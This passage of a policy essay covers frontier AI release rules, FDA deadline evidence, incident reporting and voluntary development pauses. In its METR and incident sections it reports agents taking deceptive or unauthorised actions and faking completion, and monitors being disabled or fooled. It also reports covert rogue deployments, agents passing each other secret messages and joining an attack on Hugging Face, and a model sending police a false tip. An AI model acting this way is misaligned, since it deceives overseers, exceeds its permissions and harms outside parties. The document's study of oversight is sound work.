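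On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, described the move as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. Both became available again on 1 July.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the government finished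 its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders do not know what evidence a model needs, who decides or what happens after 30 days.

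The change drew criticism from across the political spectrum. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the treatment of Anthropic arbitrary, but agrees with the company that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that secret rules would let a president favour friendly companies or give one political party early access to a model before an election. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public reasons and court review.

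The events of June show that a government can hold back a leading model within days, even in a country that has officially rejected licensing. The public can't tell whether the delay made anyone safer, because it can't compare GPT-5.6 on 26 June with GPT-5.6 on 8 July or find out whether officials spent those 12 days testing.

### What deadlines did to drug approval

The FDA has reviewed the safety of new drugs under time limits for decades. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to aim for decisions within 12 months for most new drugs and six months for urgent ones. It later shortened the 12-month target to ten months. If the FDA misses a target, the drug is not automatically approved, but companies complain and members of Congress ask questions.

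Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of review deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). Approvals had bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. The researchers compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
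|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If companies withdrew 2% of the drugs approved at other times, a ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10% of those approved near the deadline. The confidence intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare, so the study is much better evidence that a difference existed than of its size.

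FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they found no significant difference when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter's team stood by its conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and three other co-authors examined more kinds of safety problem in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this was because deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

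Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and would have had more problems anyway. The bunching shows that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions, but it is harder to prove that they made those decisions worse. The later study is also not a fully independent check, because it shares an author and much of its subject matter with the first. The link is plausible and has some support, but the fivefold figure is not a reliable measure of the deadlines' effect.

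Even if deadlines did cause some bad approvals, faster review may have been worth it. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the 1992 law brought benefits equal to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner, against a loss of at most about 56,000 years from drugs that companies later withdrew. The gains are economic values converted into years of life, and the losses leave out harmful drugs that stayed on sale.

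### Minimum periods and deadlines

A minimum testing period keeps a developer from releasing a model too early, and a deadline limits how long a reviewer can take, but either can expire before testing is complete. Suppose a thorough test takes 40 days and the developer wants to release on day 10. A 20-day minimum delays the release until day 20, when half the testing is done. If a government reviewer has 30 days to object and doesn't, the developer can release the model on day 30 with a quarter of the testing still undone. If release requires the reviewer's approval, the test can finish, but a reviewer whose superiors care about deadlines may still approve the model on day 30.

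A minimum testing period wastes time when a model is easy to assess. If a test needs only five days, a reviewer could clear the model on day 5, but a 20-day minimum would delay its release by another 15 days. A deadline puts pressure on reviewers when a model is hard to assess.

| Rule | Who decides on the release | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | The company | No minimum |
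| EU code | The developer; the Commission can act afterwards | 20 business days or more, as an example |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer | No minimum; report due by release |
| US voluntary framework | The developer on paper, the government in practice | Government access up to 30 days before release |
| US drug approval | The FDA | Target of six or ten months for a decision |

The European figure of 20 business days is a rough minimum for testing, while the American figure of "up to 30 days" is a maximum for government access. A developer that gave the US government two days would still be within the American limit. The two figures therefore set different kinds of requirement, even though 20 business days are 28 calendar days.

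Drug regulation uses both a minimum period of study and a deadline for review. The international guideline ICH E1 advises companies to study a drug intended for long-term use in at least 100 patients for a year, and in several hundred for six months, before they apply for approval. The FDA's review deadline starts only once that evidence exists. AI rules include a short review but do not require a long study before it.

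A developer loses much less by delaying a release for testing when its rivals wait too. Unlike requests to individual companies, such as those the US government made in June 2026, a minimum testing requirement for every leading developer makes them all wait.

### The cost of waiting

When a release is delayed, users lose whatever the better model would have done for them, and the drug figures suggest that such losses can exceed the harm that a delay prevents. The case against delay is especially strong in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when new models can help defenders find and fix flaws before such abilities become widely available to attackers. Each week of delay uses up part of that window.

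This is a good argument against withholding a model from everyone, but also against releasing one to everyone at once, since attackers would get it on the same day. Releasing it to vetted users first would help defenders more than either option. OpenAI's Daybreak programme already gives stronger abilities to defenders who have passed its checks, 日本時事新聞 reports, and Anthropic does much the same with Mythos. But the export controls of June 2026 took Mythos away from the organisations that Anthropic had approved.

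A wait of 12 or 19 days seems too short to hand Chinese rivals a victory, because American laboratories still have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warns that US restrictions could have that effect by slowing American companies. Uncertainty may do more damage than a short wait, because a company can't plan a launch around a decision whose criteria are secret, as it could around a known wait of four weeks. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

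Testing requirements also hurt smaller firms, though less obviously, because most of the rules are lighter for them. California's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the EU code lets small companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. But a month of expert testing costs a small developer about as much as a large one, and the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The chairs of the drafting group assumed that the safety rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised or replaced it.

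### Slow effects at the gate

None of these requirements is likely to stop a model's release because of its effects on skills, jobs or relationships over several years. California defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That definition would exclude the gradual harm of a generation of programmers never learning to read code, however large the financial loss. The US framework grew out of fears about hacking. The release thresholds for OpenAI and Anthropic models also concern sudden or extreme dangers.

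The EU code goes further than the others on paper. Developers looking for risks beyond the four mandatory ones must draw on a list of examples that includes risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. The code also treats harm that is difficult to reverse as a sign of systemic risk. A developer could therefore conclude that emotional dependence on its chatbot belongs in the assessment. But it may leave out any risk it judges not to be specific to the most advanced models, and less advanced models could also cause loneliness or loss of skills. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only the four mandatory risks.

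The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems also cover uses such as hiring and education, where many slow-developing effects would appear. The EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

A few more weeks of testing would not show a tool's long-term effects, but release rules could require preparations for measuring them, such as a record of what pupils or junior staff can do before they get the tool and a plan to test them again later. The EU code comes close to this by listing support for independent research into a model's effects as an example of post-release monitoring, but a developer can choose other examples from the list instead, such as collecting user feedback or offering rewards for reported bugs.

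## Oversight that continues after release

Because of the evidence lag, a review before release comes too early to catch slow effects. Each review also covers only one version, while an effect such as weaker skills among junior staff may build up over several. If five models contribute to the effect in a year, perhaps none of the five reviews could have found it.

Hobbhahn argues that a review at release comes too late for some sudden dangers. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

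The alternative is to assess the developer at regular intervals, regardless of what it has released lately. Assessors then look at all its models, including unreleased ones, and at what has happened since their last visit. An evaluator that gets eight working days with each of five models a year has 40 days in total but has to start again each time. With those 40 days in a single assessment, it could build new tests, follow up odd results and compare the company with how it was a year earlier. Each release would still need a check beforehand for dangers that appear immediately.

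### METR's assessments of whole companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out plans for regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR published the first, the Frontier Risk Report, on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used the models.

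METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines what AI agents inside the companies could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether safeguards would stop them. METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

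METR judged behaviour by collecting real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. A real model would have found this much harder, because the software would also have scanned its written reasoning. METR thinks monitors that covered the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

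METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The warning was timely. Mission Local reports that in June and July, about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. But no company or agency was required to act on METR's report.

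METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026. Its recommended method asks assessors to evaluate alignment by analysing a developer's internal incidents and considering whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. To evaluate control, they consider whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected. They also estimate how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

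METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies still control its access. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

METR also reviews the Risk Reports that Anthropic writes about itself. In May, METR found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Such reviews are useful to readers, but METR cannot make Anthropic correct a report. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed his mind after the August edition because it disclosed alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld.

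All of this work concerns loss of control. An assessor could use the same schedule to study slow effects by asking each year how many teenagers use a developer's products, how long the heaviest users spend on them, and how both figures have changed since a fixed date. The assessor would need data on users as well as access to models.

### Incident reporting

Incident reporting provides information between assessments. *California SB 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The public can also file reports. The office may pass reports to legislators or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must produce an anonymized yearly summary. The reports are exempt from the state's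 public records law.

New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and keep them out of public records, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law enacted in Illinois. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal duty to disclose.

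California's law failed its first important test. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. They had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI, which itself disclosed the attack, has since asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

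GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends requiring developers to report near misses as well as actual harm, including near misses during training and internal use. Suppose one in 50 AI escapes from test environments causes serious harm. A regulator told only about serious harm would learn of the problem after 50 escapes on average.

Federal agencies have moved toward continued oversight after release, but compliance is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or human oversight. The guidance also covers near misses, and the agencies ask developers to notify the government.

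A reporting deadline doesn't help while the developer is unaware of the incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and told the police in early October, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have allowed almost all of the delay between July and October.

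The investigation that follows a report may also be too narrow. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

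Developers have a reason to write guarded reports, because a candid one gives a court evidence of what they knew and when. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbour" arrangements that protect companies for reporting early. Too much protection would weaken the pressure that liability puts on developers to be careful. A narrower version could stop a court from using the report as evidence while leaving the company liable for the harm.

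Even an excellent incident system would miss most slow effects. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that caused harm or could have done so, but a slow effect, such as a trainee not learning to read contracts, doesn't happen in a single event. Regulators could instead require companies to report the same statistic every quarter. For example, OpenAI's estimate of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT would be much more useful if it were repeated regularly.

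The state laws also rely on a large developer to report incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on open models and agents, which people can run on their own computers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on news articles. One of its entries covers the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it can only include what journalists have noticed.

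### Monitoring and updating products

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lives. The company writes the monitoring plan, gathers the data (some of it from customers), and corrects problems. It must report serious incidents to national authorities, which can order changes or take the product off the market.

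This could reveal that a recruitment tool has started to reject more older applicants. It is less likely to reveal that recruiters have become worse at judging applicants on their own, because the plan is meant to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The company also has little reason to look for problems that customers haven't noticed.

The EU code for general-purpose models requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception is when a more capable model is due within a month. A developer that releases models quickly could use this exception often, which would again tie its reports to its release schedule.

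US law has a way to supervise medical devices that keep changing. Since 2022, it has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will test each one and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change requires one.

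For example, a company that sells polyp-marking software might plan to retrain it every year on new images. Its plan could allow an update only if the retrained version finds at least as many polyps in a fixed set of recordings as the approved version did, with no more false alarms. The law also limits the moving-baseline problem by requiring any manufacturer that compares its own device with this one to use the version that the FDA reviewed, not a later one changed under the plan.

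The company usually runs these tests itself, and they cover the software but not the doctors. The FDA could also ask for a yearly sample of examinations done without the software. The method would be much harder to apply to frontier models, because a developer can't list in advance what people will do with a model's new abilities.

### Usage data and long-term studies

Developers publish some of what they know about how people use their models. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about a million conversations without any person reading them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, though the Harvard economist David Deming was also an author.

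The study is good evidence of what adults used ChatGPT for, since outsiders could not have produced these figures. But it left out business accounts and users who said they were under 18, so it is poor evidence of how ChatGPT was used in offices or schools. It also measured what people asked for and did not track how they changed.

In December 2025, *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the study, had left OpenAI after warning colleagues that its economic research team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. The published figures may still be correct, but such pressure means that a lack of bad news from a developer is not evidence that nothing bad is happening. Developers could reduce this problem by registering each study publicly before they know its results, as companies do with clinical trials.

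Independent researchers need a right to the data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them one for the largest online platforms and search engines. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project and the researcher's independence from commercial interests, then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets. This process covers a chatbot only if the European Commission classes it as a very large platform or search engine. Even with full access, researchers would see only conversations, and would need users' permission to link those conversations with exam results or medical records.

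Long-term cohort studies instead follow a group of people over time. The publicly funded Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study recruited almost 12,000 American children aged nine and ten between 2016 and 2018, and planned to follow them for ten years. It therefore has measurements of the same people from before and after ChatGPT's release. As in the 28-day chatbot trial, however, heavy users may already have differed from the other participants. Such a study can also be too slow to inform policy, since its participants have left school by the time the last results appear.

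Scheduled reviews from a fixed baseline are cheaper because they can test new people each time. The United States has given schoolchildren broadly the same reading test, the long-term trend assessment, since 1971. The latest round for 13-year-olds took place between October and December 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, which makes it an unusually good baseline. A later round could show whether reading had changed since then, though not whether AI was the cause. But the tests need continued funding, and in February 2025 the US Education Department cancelled the round for 17-year-olds.

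### A staggered rollout

A public body that plans to give everyone a tool can learn much more by introducing it in stages, in random order. Health workers in the Gambia did this from 1986, introducing hepatitis B vaccination area by area over about four years. Because the order was random, researchers could later compare liver cancer in children born before and after the vaccine reached their area.

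Suppose a health service wants to give trainee doctors an AI tool for diagnosis, but worries that they won't learn to diagnose patients on their own. The service has 60 hospitals with 15 new trainees each. It randomly divides the hospitals into three groups of 20. Group A gets the tool immediately, group B after 18 months and group C after 36 months. All 900 trainees take a test of written cases, without AI, at the start, at 18 months and at 36 months. The table shows invented results.

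| Average share of cases correct without AI | Start | Month 18 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| Group B | 60% | 70% | 74% |
| Group C | 60% | 70% | 78% |

Over three years with the tool, group A's unaided skill rose by ten points, while group C's rose by 18, so the tool left group A eight points below where it would otherwise have been. If the health service had looked only at group A, it might have concluded that the tool was harmless.

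Trainees in the same hospital share teachers and patients, so a group of 300 gives researchers less information than 300 unrelated people would. The usual correction divides the number of trainees by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per hospital and ρ measures how alike trainees in the same hospital are. With *m* = 15 and ρ = 0.05, each group counts as about 176 people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error for the difference between A and C is about 2.5 points, so an eight-point gap would be clear.

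If the developer replaces the model every ten weeks, group A will use about 16 versions in three years, so the trial measures the effect of having an up-to-date tool rather than any single version. Group B helps show whether that effect changes with newer models. It loses four points during its first 18 months with the tool, the same as group A lost with older versions. This suggests newer models have not changed the effect much, although group B's trainees were more experienced when they started.

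The health service should decide beforehand how it will use the results. If group A trails by more than five points at month 18, it might postpone group B's start and add practice without AI. It should also record diagnostic mistakes in everyday work, because a tool that prevents many of them could be worth some loss of unaided skill. If the benefit is large and clear, it would be wrong to make group C's patients wait three years.

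Trainees who use chatbots on their own phones would make the groups harder to compare. If 30% of group C did so as heavily as group A used the official tool, an eight-point effect would appear as 5.6 points. The design therefore works best for tools whose distribution a public body controls. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox would delay the most dangerous uses, whereas this trial chooses who waits by lottery, which makes the groups comparable.

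### Rules that can change quickly

An expiry date forces legislators to review a rule. The 1992 law that introduced fees and review targets for new drugs expires every five years unless Congress renews it, which it has done each time. Each renewal lets Congress act on new evidence, but it also gives companies a chance to lobby for weaker rules, and a useful law could lapse because of an unrelated political dispute.

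Legislators can also set a goal and let a specialised body write the technical details. The European Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Delegation can also be slow, and European standards bodies missed their 2025 target for standards on high-risk AI, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules on those systems.

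Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to act as regulators. Every AI developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of supervision, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

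Licensed private regulators could bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire, but developers would prefer lenient ones. Suppose leniency brings a regulator an extra $20 million a year in fees, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the government has more than a 20% chance of catching it each year. The government may be able to achieve that for car accidents. For a loss of skills that takes five years to show, the chance of catching a regulator in its first year of leniency is close to zero, so the government would have to check the regulator's methods as well as its results.

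### What exists in late 2026

| Instrument | Status |
|---|---|
| Regular outside assessment of developers | Voluntary; METR has run two exercises |
| Incident reporting | In force in California and the EU; in New York from January 2027; US federal practices are voluntary |
| EU monitoring of high-risk systems | Enacted, but the main requirements for these systems are postponed |
| Approved change plans | In force for US medical devices |
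| Researchers' access to data | In force in the EU for the largest platforms and search engines |
| Long-term cohorts and repeated tests | Running where public bodies fund them |
| Staggered rollouts | An established research method that the main AI laws do not require |
| Licensed private regulators for AI | Proposal |

The FRONTIER Act would add independent evaluation and reporting across the United States. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

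### Capture, enforcement and rules that never settle

Continuing oversight brings regulators and developers into regular contact, which increases the risk of capture, where regulators start to serve the industry they supervise. The few people who understand frontier models well move between regulators and developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on how to carry out SB 53. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this shows bad faith, and a regulator without such people would understand less. Rules on changing jobs, public funding for assessors, and publishing more of the evidence would reduce the risk.

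Weak enforcement is a more immediate problem. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An earlier draft of the bill required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law does not, so the state mostly has to rely on what developers and whistleblowers report.

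Companies also object that frequently changing rules are hard to plan for, and small firms can least afford lawyers to follow every revision. Frequent changes can also make figures from different years hard to compare. If a state receives 10 incident reports one year, adds near misses to its definition and receives 60 the next, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from the new definition. The state could avoid this by counting incidents under both definitions for several years. Similarly, a regulator can update its tests for new models as often as it likes, provided it keeps measuring people's skills and employment in the same way.

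## Slowing down alone or by agreement

Monitoring after release does not change how often developers release new models. If they replaced their models less often, evaluators would have more time to test each one, and researchers could study the effects of a single version. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily slowed part of their work and asked for rules that would also slow their rivals. They were mainly concerned about security and loss of control, rather than effects on skills or relationships.

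### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first slowed down after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also cites early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the paper.

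OpenAI used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and to extend its monitoring. The monitoring software is now meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the job. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. The pause improved OpenAI's security, but Apollo had only three days to test Astra.

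From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. Monitoring software automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has got online anyway, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, two days before the pause ended. A developer that pauses training can still sell models it has already trained, so customers may not notice any delay.

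### Anthropic's promise and its delay

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this requirement with a promise to delay development if Anthropic has a significant lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

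The new promise commits Anthropic to much less. It lapses when a rival catches up, which usually takes a few months, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead. But the old promise held only as long as the company was willing to keep it, since Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked.

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). By November it had decided to delay its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote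 that the time would go mainly to improving alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

Six weeks is about 40% of the three and a half months that Tunguz found between large gains at the frontier, so the delay could be expensive. But Anthropic already had an unreleased model, from November, that was better than its best product, Claude Fable 5.2. The unreleased model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests, while Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The company can keep developing and selling such models while it waits to train the next one.

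### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted a way to slow this research if it became necessary. They did not call for an immediate pause.

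The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)). It had 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Because employees signed it, the statement did not commit any company to anything.

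The companies have taken similar positions. Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards and promote compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

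That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries and their companies agree on common standards and limits, and that these countries try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers a full halt to training neither feasible nor desirable.

### What would make a developer keep its word

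Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does best by breaking an agreement, although all of them would be better off if everyone kept it. The invented figures for an extra week of testing show how this could happen. The week is worth $100 million to a developer, but waiting costs it $500 million if it waits alone and $50 million if its rivals wait too. The table also assumes that a developer that releases while its rivals wait gains $450 million by taking their customers. It shows a developer's gain or loss compared with everyone releasing immediately.

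| | Rivals wait | Rivals release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | +$50 million | −$400 million |
| Developer releases | +$450 million | $0 |

The developer does better by releasing, whatever its rivals do. If the others wait, it earns an extra $400 million by breaking the agreement. To prevent this, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed $400 million, so with a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to be more than $800 million.

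California's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter a violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion for a company that matched Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter of the year. That would be enough to deter a violation if the chance of detection were above about 20%.

Rivals can also respond to a breach by ending the agreement. The offender then loses the $50 million it would have gained from each round in which everyone waited. After eight rounds, or about a year and a half at one round every ten weeks, these losses equal what it gained by cheating. A developer that expects the agreement to collapse sooner than that anyway has little reason to keep it.

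The agreement also has to include every developer that could take many of the members' customers. If one strong rival stays outside, the cost of waiting moves back towards $500 million. The agreement can work only if its members agree on what to limit and can measure it.

### Choosing what to limit

Computing power is easy to count, but a legal threshold based on it can miss advanced models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 applies only above that number. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. It expects the change to affect it more than most developers because it believes its training is more efficient, so it has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

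In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that the number of operations is a poor guide because better methods have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in ability. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run.

In November, Pachocki proposed limits that rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Developers can measure it early, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary test scores do. Kaplan's main objection is that it misses everything a model learns afterwards. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's index:

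| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A limit on pretraining could also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because models can learn to maximise badly designed rewards. As evidence, he reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests. This evidence is weak because the best-behaved model was also the best at recognising when it was being tested.

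Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could manipulate perplexity. In their example, a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score. They would still support a limit, with auditors to look for such tricks and a neutral body to settle disputes, because the parties could improve the standard later. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research.

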